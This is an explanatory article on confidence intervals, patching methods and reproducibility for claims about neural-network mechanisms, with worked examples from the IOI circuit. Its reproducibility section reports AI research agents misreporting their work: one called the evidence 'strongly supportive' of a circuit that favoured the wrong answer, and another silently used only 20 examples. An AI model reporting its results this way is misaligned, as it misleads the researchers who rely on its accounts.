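# Confidence intervals and error bars for claims about the internal mechanisms of neural networks

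## What is a mechanistic claim, and what could an error bar on it mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights and its activations (the numbers its parts produce while it processes an input) to try to identify which parts are responsible for a given behaviour and what those parts do. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with behavioural study, which records only inputs and outputs. A typical mechanistic finding is that certain attention heads carry out a particular task. Researchers usually publish it as a single result, without the margin of error that would accompany an opinion poll or a drug trial. What such a margin could measure depends on how they arrived at the finding.

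### Components, edges and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This vector, the residual stream, is a running total. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after three layers is

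h₃ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + Attn₃ + MLP₃,

where h₀ encodes the token and its position, and the other terms are the outputs of the two kinds of block in each layer. An attention block consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the total at the final position into a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

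A component is any part that a researcher can alter separately, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Each component's input is the sum of what earlier components have added, so a connection, or edge, runs from every component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges between the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges that someone claims is enough to carry out a particular behaviour.

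### Patching one head

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The paper measures how well the model does the task by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". This logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

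Activation patching tests whether a given head matters to this behaviour. It uses two prompts and three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, explains. In the first run, the model gets the clean prompt, which is the sentence above, and its logit difference is 3.5 (the numbers in this example are invented). For the second run, the researcher changes the second "John" to "Sally" to make a counterfactual, or corrupted, prompt. Neither Mary nor John is now the obvious answer, and the logit difference falls to 0.1. The researcher saves the activations of every component from this run. In the third run, the model gets the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one head with its saved value from the second run and lets everything downstream recompute. If the logit difference is now 3.1, patching that head has reduced it by 0.4.

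In the notation of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the importance score of component e is

S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x)).

Here Y is the logit difference, x is the clean prompt, x_corr is the counterfactual prompt, and M_e is the component's activation on the prompt in brackets. For the head above, the score is 3.1 − 3.5 = −0.4, which most people would report as an effect of 0.4.

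The result of this procedure depends on the direction of the patch and the choice of counterfactual prompt. Copying counterfactual activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, whereas copying clean activations into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an output that requires both A and B. Breaking either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so the two experiments yield different lists of important components. A counterfactual prompt that changes only the repeated name picks out components that depend on the repetition, while one that changes all the names picks out nearly everything involved. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, says that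 the counterfactual largely defines the task.

### From scores to a circuit

One prompt pair gives little information about a task, so researchers average the scores over many pairs. To turn these averages into a circuit, some researchers rank the edges and keep the top few hundred, while others keep every edge whose effect exceeds a threshold. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated a version of the threshold rule. Its algorithm works backwards from the output and permanently deletes an edge if the deletion shifts the model's predictions by less than a set amount. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

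The usual check on the result is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. The researcher runs the clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit set to its counterfactual value, and records the average logit difference m. If the whole model scores b on clean prompts and b′ on counterfactual ones, Hanna and colleagues compute faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′). For example, if b = 3.5, b′ = 0.1 and m = 3.0, faithfulness is 2.9/3.4, or 85%. Wang and colleagues instead replaced everything outside their circuit of 26 heads with average activations from sentences containing three unrelated names, and compared logit differences directly. The circuit fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance. The 85% and 87% would measure different quantities, because the two methods use different replacement activations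 and only the first subtracts a baseline.

### What is uncertain about a deterministic network

With its weights fixed, the network gives the same logits for the same prompt every time. Measuring the effect on the Mary-and-John pair again would give 0.4 again, so an error bar on the effect for that pair would have zero width.

But nobody is interested in Mary and John for their own sake. The claim is about sentences of this type, and the researcher has run only some of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the corresponding point about benchmark scores, and treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. The variance of an average score over n questions then has two parts:

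(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n.

Var(x) measures how much the expected score varies between questions, and E[σ²] measures the randomness in the model's answer to any one question. Reading probabilities directly from the model, instead of sampling an answer, removes E[σ²] but leaves Var(x). In patching experiments, the researcher reads the logits directly, so all the remaining variance comes from which prompts and counterfactuals happened to be in the set.

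An error bar therefore needs a population before it can mean anything, and the exact population quantity that a measurement is supposed to estimate is the estimand. For one head, Méloux and colleagues write it as

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)],

the mean importance score over the whole distribution of clean and counterfactual prompts.

The estimand is easy to leave vague, even for something as simple as GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, Mueller and colleagues 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model, 79.7%. Sampling error cannot explain the gaps, since a 95% interval around 99.3% on 100,000 prompts is only about ±0.05 percentage points. The figures differ because they measure different quantities. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model ranked "Mary" above "John", Mueller and colleagues scored the text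 the model generated, and each group built its own set of prompts. All three figures may be right, but "the accuracy of GPT-2 small on IOI" does not identify a single quantity. The same problem applies to a head's importance score, which involves more choices.

### Intervals, and what they promise

Suppose a researcher scores a head on 100 prompt pairs and finds a mean effect of 0.40, with a standard deviation between pairs of 0.20. The standard error measures how far the mean would typically move with a new set of pairs. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs, or 0.20/√100 = 0.02. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.36 to 0.44. Using four times as many pairs would halve the interval's width but would not reduce the spread between pairs, so the head's effect on any particular pair could still easily be 0.1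 or 0.7.

The "95%" refers to coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. If a thousand laboratories each drew 100 pairs from the same population and computed an interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain μ_e. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage describes the long series of intervals, not any single one, and that the figure holds only if the assumptions do, including random sampling and no selection of results after the fact. Random sampling is a doubtful assumption for IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues made theirs from 15 sentence templates, so a hundred of them may carry less information than a hundred independent sentences.

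The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure before the data are in. Afterwards, the interval either contains μ_e or does not, so it is a mistake to say that μ_e has a 95% probability of lying between 0.36 and 0.44. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". A researcher who wants to make that kind of probability statement needs a Bayesian credible interval. This requires a prior, an assumption about which effect sizes were plausible before seeing the data, which the data then update into a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. With some priors the two intervals are numerically identical, as *An Early Stage Researcher's Primer on Systems Medicine Terminology* notes, and only their interpretation differs.

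### Four claims of rising strength

All of this works well for one head's mean effect. Papers in mechanistic interpretability generally make stronger claims, each of which introduces further sources of variation.

| Claim | What could have come out differently | What an error bar would report |
|---|---|---|
| This head's mean effect on these prompts is 0.4 | The prompts and counterfactuals drawn; approximation error, if a faster method stands in for patching | An interval around 0.4 |
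| This set of edges is the circuit | Also the type of counterfactual, the metric, the scoring method and the selection rule | How often each edge returns when one repeats the analysis |
| This circuit implements algorithm X | Also the rival algorithms considered and the tests used to separate them | The support for X against named rivals |
| Models of this kind implement X | Also the training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), the training data, and the size and family of the model | The share of such models in which X holds |

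Even the most modest claim is ambiguous. If "these prompts" means the hundred that the researcher ran, the mean has no sampling error. The interval from 0.36 to 0.44 applies only if the phrase means prompts *like* these. The standard error also accounts for random variation in the counterfactual, such as whether the third name is Sally or Alice. But replacing all three names changes the estimand, and no standard error computed under the old rule accounts for that.

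A circuit is a set of edges, so its uncertainty can't be written as a plus-or-minus on a single number. Each edge is either in or out, and a small error in estimating its effect can add or remove it. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and an edge's true mean effect is also 0.05. Sampling noise will put the edge in the circuit about half the time, however many prompts the researcher uses. If 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small were within one standard error of the threshold, about 325 edges would be unsettled, several times the 68 that Conmy and colleagues kept for their year-completion circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts does change circuits considerably. A natural error bar would be how often each edge appears across repeated analyses, or a measure of how much the circuits from two such analyses overlap.

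A claim about what algorithm a circuit implements is an interpretation, and it rests on a different kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues propose that the IOI circuit finds all the names in the sentence, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. They assign each step to a class of heads and support the assignments with separate experiments. For example, the heads thought to output the answer should copy whatever name they attend to. In a direct test of the weights, they did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

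If the model uses this algorithm, it should also fail when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without it. When they instead added an extra mention of John, which should do no harm, the figure was 0.4%. This is decent evidence, although they concede that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

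Even with a very tight confidence interval around that 23.4%, we would know only how often the model errs on such sentences, not how probable the three-step algorithm is. Other algorithms might also err on a repeated "Mary", and someone must write them down before we can weigh them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between causal relevance and causal role. An intervention can establish that a component affects the behaviour and still be consistent with several accounts of what the component does.

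Claims about a class of models change the population again, from prompts to trained networks. GPT-2 small is then a sample of one, and the 100,000 prompts do not enlarge it. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small group of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested something more complicated than in the smaller model. Two networks could run the same algorithm on quite different heads, so a claim could hold at one level of detail and fail at another. A claim that "models of this kind implement X" therefore has to define X at a stated level of detail before anyone can count the models in which it holds.

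### Estimation and identification

Collecting more data usually narrows a wide interval, but it does not reduce some of the uncertainty described above, which is a problem of identification rather than estimation. Estimation means approximating a population quantity from a limited sample, while identification concerns whether knowing that quantity exactly would be enough to tell if the claim is true.

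Suppose two heads, A and B, are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output. Patching either head alone lowers the logit difference by 0.5. One explanation is that each head independently adds 0.5. Another is that a later component adds 0.5 only when it receives signals from both heads, so losing either signal removes the full 0.5. Both explanations predict the same result whenever only one head is patched, so single-head patching couldn't distinguish them even if a million prompts gave 0.500 ± 0.001 for each head. Patching both heads at once would lower the logit difference by 1.0 if they act independently and by 0.5 if they act jointly, and a few dozen prompts would probably be enough to tell which explanation is right.

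Without that experiment, a researcher could conclude that "these two heads contribute independently" and be wrong, even if the interval around 0.5 has perfect coverage. The width of the interval would not reveal the error. A result that changes from sample to sample may mean that several mechanisms fit the data equally well, or only that there were too few prompts. Méloux and colleagues say that the instability they measured does not prove the first explanation.

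Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, treat the two-head problem in general form. They point out that circuit explanations routinely reuse effects measured one head at a time, assuming that a head with an effect of +0.5 would still have that effect after an earlier head changed. They add that patching single heads generally cannot test this assumption, and they ran the interventions that can on one connection in the IOI circuit. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. The assumption was nearly right in that instance, though they regard the result as exploratory.

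## How often do interpretability papers report uncertainty, and can their results be reproduced?

Nobody appears to have counted how many mechanistic interpretability papers report error bars, or how many repeat their measurements over prompts or training seeds. The closest evidence comes from research on automated reviewing. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's write-up, runs its code and marks the project against a checklist. One item requires error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the main results, and an explanation of what variability these capture. Six of ten human-written projects passed this item, and none of the twenty produced by an AI research agent did.

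Six out of ten is a very rough figure. If the ten projects were a random sample of the field, a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from 26% to 88%. They were probably not random, since they include well-known work such as the paper that introduced a method for locating and editing facts in GPT models. The marking is a smaller concern. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on every project and counted a pass only when all three runs agreed on it, but the failure rate across all thirty projects stayed at 80% when they used the majority verdict instead. Human experts using the same checklist also agreed with most of MechEvalAgent's verdicts on this group of items.

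### What the error bars measure

A paper's error bars may not cover the variation that matters to its claim. A submission checklist attached to some recent papers includes a question about which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the random initialisation of a model or the split between training and test data, but authors' practices vary widely.

Six papers illustrate the range of practice, but they can't give a rate for the field because five date from 2026 and none is among its best-known circuit or feature papers. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines how circuits change with the inputs used to find them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) presents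 a way to certify claims about a network's computations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes interpretability work by an AI agent with tools. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, built a system of AI agents that proposes and tests hypotheses about mechanisms.

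| Paper | Uncertainty reported | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani | 95% intervals from 50 resamples of 500 data points | Images |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Hypothesis tests, corrected for the number of tests | Inputs and models |
| *The price of knowing how a network computes* | Bootstrap intervals for some quantities; a guaranteed error rate for each certified claim | Simulated datasets; each live audit of a language model ran once |
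| *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* | Mean and standard deviation | Three seeds |
| *Retrieval is Enough* | A checklist answer that all error bars are much smaller than the effects | Not named in that answer |
| Wang, Fang and colleagues | 95% intervals for behaviour after training; single figures for the effects of removing heads | Three training runs for the behaviour |

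Nainani used the bootstrap, which estimates variability by resampling the data many times and repeating the measurement. The paper compares five ways of training a network and concludes that penalising long connections between neurons makes circuits easier to find. But it tested only one network per training method and resampled only the images. The intervals therefore apply only to those five networks, and circuits might not be easier to find in a second network trained with the same penalty.

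*Mechanist* reports error bars for its behavioural results but not for its main mechanistic ones. One experiment tested whether a model could pick up unsafe laboratory habits from apparently safe training data, and its 95% intervals cover three training runs per condition. Another identified attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, and found that switching off one head cut the model's accuracy at reporting what another person believes from 0.86 to 0.34. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a drop unless the test had very few questions.

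The claim that this head is specific to other people's beliefs is harder to judge. After reading about someone's false belief, the model stated the true fact with an accuracy of 0.78 when every head was intact and 0.71 when this head was switched off. If the test had 100 questions, the difference could well be noise, whereas with 10,000 it would be a real side effect. A confidence interval would have helped the reader distinguish between these possibilities.

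Error bars over three runs also need a label, because the same three results can produce bars that differ in length by a factor of four. If three seeds give results with standard deviation *s*, a bar showing the standard deviation extends *s* either side of the mean, and a bar showing the standard error extends *s*/√3, or 0.58*s*. A 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 × 0.58*s*, or about 2.5*s*. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the true spread. A reader who mistakes a standard deviation over three seeds for a 95% interval will think the result is more than twice as precise as it is.

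A single run can still provide a guarantee if the method includes one. *The price of knowing how a network computes* registers 224 claims about language models in advance and certifies 220 of them, with a false discovery rate of 5.1%. On average, no more than about 11 of the 220 should be false. But the false discovery rate doesn't show how much the results would differ in a second audit.

It also helps to know how many tests came out negative, because the significant results alone can give a very different impression. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 160 tests in one set of analyses. After correction, 38 were significant, but none of the 20 on circuit quality were.

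### Claims that go further than the method

A good interval doesn't help much if the sentence beside it claims more than the experiment measured. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how often the wording of a claim outruns its evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and scored each on the "causal ladder" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. The ladder has three rungs:

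- Association: two things occur together. A typical method is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. Typical wording is "correlates with" or "is decodable from".
- Intervention: changing one thing changes another, on average. Activation patching belongs here, as does the word "mediates".
- Counterfactual: what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The study also puts claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique on this rung, along with wording such as "performs", "encodes" and "the circuit".

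Each claim received one score for its method and another for its wording, and it had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method. Calling a patching result "the circuit" gives a gap of one rung, because patching doesn't rule out other circuits. Saying that a model "encodes" a concept because a probe can detect it gives a gap of two rungs.

Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. Most gaps were one rung, while 12.4% of all claims had a gap of two. The average share of claims with a gap was 64% in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35% in the seven on applied work. The share was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the reason for the gaps.

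Joshi and colleagues give a 95% interval of 44% to 63% for the overall gap rate. They resampled whole papers instead of single claims because claims from the same paper tend to be similar. The interval accounts only for the choice of papers, and the choice of annotator matters more. The main annotator was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model working under human oversight. When seven models scored the same claims from identical instructions, their gap rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and its rate was 41.9%, below the interval calculated from its earlier scores.

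The seven models agreed fairly well about methods but less well about wording. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 as their threshold in advance.

Part of the problem is that the words have no settled meaning. The paper's scoring instructions place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only associational evidence. By the checklist's standard, a probing result described with "encodes" would have no gap. The rate also falls to 47% if 12 claims are treated as having no gap because their wording was merely conventional.

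The study is therefore decent evidence that loose causal wording is common, but weak evidence for any exact percentage. It is not evidence about how many findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues say that the rate "should not be cited as evidence that mechanistic interpretability findings are untrustworthy". A paper that hedges a claim gets the same score as one that states it flatly. They also describe a paper whose claim of "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm went beyond its methods, although several groups have since replicated its findings.

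### Rerunning, repeating and retesting

Joshi and colleagues also recorded whether anyone had replicated each claim, but they give no totals, so the field has no replication rate to compare with the gap rate. Calculating one would first require a definition of replication, because people use "reproduce" to mean at least three things. Rerunning means running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the same numbers. Repeating means applying the same analysis to new data, such as new prompts. Retesting means designing a new experiment to test the original claim.

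Rerunning a paper's code is the least demanding test of reproducibility. If the results match, the code works and the authors reported its output correctly. Even so, more than 90% of the thirty projects that Bai and colleagues examined failed at least one reproducibility item.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because it combines human-written and agent-written projects and counts a failure on any of about ten items. If each of ten items failed independently in 20% of projects, 89% of projects would fail at least one. Some items concern tidiness. One penalises code that duplicates an earlier computation, and on that item the human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent only 30–40% of the time. Overall, human-written projects passed 79% of items and agent-written ones about 75%.

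Among the human-written projects, one on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of its evaluations, including its tests of robustness to attack. Another, on how models keep track of characters' beliefs, included a notebook that wouldn't open. These faults prevent outsiders from checking the results, but they aren't evidence that the results are false.

Some of the agent-written projects had a more serious problem. One research agent was asked to rediscover the IOI circuit. The circuit it proposed retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name on average. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was drawing on published work in its training data. If so, its agreement with the literature did not independently confirm the published findings.

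In another agent-written project, on how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's. MechEvalAgent obtained 0.72 and marked the project as failing because the difference exceeded the permitted 5%. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent used them all. If 0.66 is an ordinary correlation over 20 independent examples, its 95% interval is roughly 0.31 to 0.85, which easily includes 0.72. The real fault was the undisclosed choice of 20 examples, and a fixed 5% tolerance is a poor test when the original estimate is this imprecise.

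Repeating an analysis on new data will almost never give exactly the same number, so researchers need to know how large a difference to expect. Suppose one group finds that patching a head has an effect of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.02, and a second group uses new prompts of the same kind and finds 0.34, with a standard error of 0.03. The standard error of the difference is √(0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.036, so a 95% interval for the difference of 0.06 runs from −0.01 to 0.13. This interval includes zero, so the two results are compatible, though there could still be a real difference. If the first group had published only "0.40", nobody could calculate this interval, and readers would have to rely on their own judgment to decide whether the second group had reproduced the result.

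MechEvalAgent's check on new data is much looser than this. A finding passes if the agent can verify it on at least one new example, with up to three attempts to find a suitable one. If each attempt is an independent draw, a finding that holds for only half of new inputs would pass a single run seven times out of eight, and all three runs about two times out of three. All the generalisation failures came from human-written projects. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code written for one architecture, so the pattern doesn't show that the agents' findings were more general.

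### Starting again from the claim

Retesting a claim with a new experiment can reveal problems that rerunning the original code would repeat, such as an unsuitable control or an unrepresentative set of prompts. Wang, Fang and colleagues ran the largest such retest described here. They chose 16 recent interpretability papers and gave three AI systems the claim from each, but not the paper or its code. The systems were Mechanist; Claude Code, a general coding agent; and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Each system had to design and run its own experiments.

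Three human experts scored the attempts on how the system used its data, designed the experiment, carried it out and analysed the results. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on these four measures, ahead of both other systems. These scores rate the quality of the work. Wang, Fang and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 claims held up.

Readers cannot infer that number from the scores, because an attempt gets credit if its conclusion matches the original paper's, or if it differs and the system plausibly explains the discrepancy. A well-run experiment that contradicted the paper could therefore score highly. The scoring may still favour agreement, since a system has to justify its conclusion only when it disagrees with the paper. To measure replication, researchers would have to specify in advance what result would count against each claim, and then report every outcome.

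Results are also harder to check when the new experiment uses a different method from the old one. In one case the right method for steering a model was Recursive Feature Machines, but Claude Code substituted Contrastive Activation Addition. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. If Claude Code's attempt had failed, it would have been hard to tell whether the claim was false or the substitute method was too weak.

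Human researchers have the same difficulty. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups. Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded that both explanations were partly right, and that they could not be compared directly because the studies had used different experimental methods.

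Settling the conflict required a common framework in which both sets of results could be stated. Rerunning either study's code would not have exposed the conflict, since each could reproduce its own published numbers perfectly. Narrower confidence intervals would not have settled it, because the two groups had measured different things. This single case shows that a contradiction can remain after peer review and a successful rerun, but not how often such conflicts occur.

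Lan and colleagues argue that the field loses much of the checking researchers already do. Researchers post partial replications, failed attempts and corrections in forum threads, on Discord and on Twitter, where others struggle to find them. Such work also advances a career much less than a new paper does. They propose a shared platform where people could attach these results to the relevant claims and the community could use them to develop guidelines. The platform would alert people following a claim if another claim it depended on later failed.

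Lan and colleagues don't want the guidelines to become a test of whether a paper is correct, because a study could meet every requirement and still be wrong. The more immediate benefit might be a record of both failed and successful replications, which is needed to calculate a replication rate. The platform is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that it depends on a community of active users they haven't yet recruited.

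## How precisely can the causal effect of one component be measured?

A researcher can measure the effect of patching one component on one prompt pair exactly, apart from rounding error. Uncertainty comes from averaging over prompts and from the fast approximations that many researchers use because exact patching is slow.

### The indirect effect

Statisticians call the importance score S(e, x, x_corr) an indirect effect. In the Mary-and-John example, switching from the clean to the counterfactual prompt lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.1. This total effect of −3.4 reaches the output through many components. The indirect effect through component e is the change in logit difference when the model runs on x but only e's output is replaced with its output on x_corr. For the head in that example, it is −0.4. The indirect effects of all the components need not add up to −3.4, because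 components can interact.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that computing the population mean, μ_e, exactly would require patching on every pair in the declared distribution of prompts. Researchers therefore estimate it from a sample.

Researchers also have to state how they treat the sign of an effect. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its mean effect, but their fast estimate averages the absolute values of the separate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) also averages absolute values. Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.5 on the rest. Its mean effect is 0, and its mean absolute effect is 0.5. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities. The mean absolute effect is also above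 zero for almost any component, so a confidence interval for it that excludes zero is no evidence that the component helps or hurts on average. For example, if a head's effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, its mean absolute effect is about 0.16.

### Spread between prompts

Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt pair at a time, on the IOI and year-completion tasks. For each edge, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the absolute mean. It was often close to 0.5 for exact patching and often above 1 for edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation. They conclude that the signal for any given edge is weak relative to the noise, which makes it precarious to identify a stable circuit from a finite sample.

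The precision of a mean effect depends on the number of prompts as well as the spread across them. The standard error relative to the mean is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) divided by √n, where n is the number of independent prompts. With a coefficient of 0.5 and 100 prompts, the relative standard error is 0.5/10, or 5%. With a coefficient of 1, it is 10%, and the 1,000 IOI sentences that Hanna and colleagues generated would reduce it to about 3% if they were independent. The researcher should fix the number of prompts in advance, because an ordinary interval loses its coverage if someone keeps adding prompts until the result looks good.

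The ratio also becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, as it must be for many of the 32,491 edges. An edge with a mean effect of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a ratio of 10, but it would fall below any sensible threshold for inclusion in a circuit. Similarly, EAP scores had a higher ratio than the exact effects even though their standard deviation was generally smaller, because their means had shrunk even more.

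None of this makes circuits stable, because edges close to the threshold can still drop in or out.

The spread is still worth reporting because it can help distinguish between mechanisms. A mean effect of 0.4 could come from a head that contributes about 0.4 on every prompt, or from one that contributes 2.0 on a fifth of prompts and nothing on the rest. The coefficient of variation would be near 0 for the first head and 2 for the second. With enough prompts, both would have a narrow interval around 0.4, but "this head contributes 0.4 to the task" would poorly describe the second head.

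### EAP and EAP-IG

Méloux and colleagues calculate that exactly patching every edge in GPT-2 small takes two model runs per edge for each prompt pair, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 pairs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch in the much larger Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

EAP replaces these runs with a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes slightly. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

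S ≈ (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v Y(x),

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and ∇_v Y(x) is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to v's input, taken on the clean prompt. Two forward runs and one backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients) give scores for every edge at once, so 100 pairs need only 300 passes.

The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the patched value. Suppose an edge carries a single number, patching raises it by 2, and the logit difference falls by 0.1 per unit near the clean value. EAP then estimates an effect of −0.2. If the fall gets steeper along the way, the true effect might be −0.4, twice the EAP estimate.

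More prompts will not remove this error if the output curves in a similar way on most of them. Suppose the true patching effect is −0.40, but EAP scores average −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% interval is −0.24 to −0.16 with 100 prompts and narrows to −0.204 to −0.196 with 10,000. Both intervals are valid for the mean EAP score, but neither contains the true patching effect.

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which gradients miss important components. One is saturation. If a head's attention already falls almost entirely on one token, a slight change hardly moves it, so the gradient is near zero even though a full patch could move the attention elsewhere. The other is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the 0.90 by 10%, the estimated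 total is 0.01.

EAP scores can be too large or too small. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP explained only 27% of the variance in the exact scores, and its scores were about twice as large as the exact ones. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that EAP scores were generally too small. Multiplying every EAP score by the same constant therefore can't correct these errors.

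EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is Hanna and colleagues' remedy for gradients that are near zero on the clean prompt. It averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

S ≈ (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v Y(x_corr + (k/m)(x − x_corr)), for k = 1 to m.

The blending happens in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input, and five blends were enough in practice. On all six tasks, EAP-IG scores correlated with exact patching at above 0.8, more strongly than EAP scores did. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and the differences between the two methods were small compared with the errors. These findings are compatible because doubling every score would change the errors but not the correlation.

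Using more blends wouldn't remove the bias either, because EAP-IG blends the whole prompt and so takes gradients in a network where the other components have changed too. If only the patched component moved from its clean to its counterfactual value, the averaged gradient would converge on the exact effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

### Measuring the bias

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the gradient method as

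½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where δ is the change in the activation and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes along the way. In the single-number example, δ is 2 and a Hessian of −0.1 gives ½ × (−0.1) × 2² = −0.2, exactly the missing half of the effect.

The average error on the five most important components, measured as a percentage of the range of true effects, ran from 7% to 69% over fourteen combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on IOI it was 18%. Moving one head at a time along the path, which does converge, cut that to 3.3% with ten steps, but takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models of 8 billion parameters or more. Adding the Hessian term once reduced the error to 12% with a fifth as many backward passes. Adding it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3.0%, but needs as many backward passes as the ten-step method. A single Hessian step can also overshoot,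 as it did for Pythia-410M on IOI, where it raised the error from 22% to 47%.

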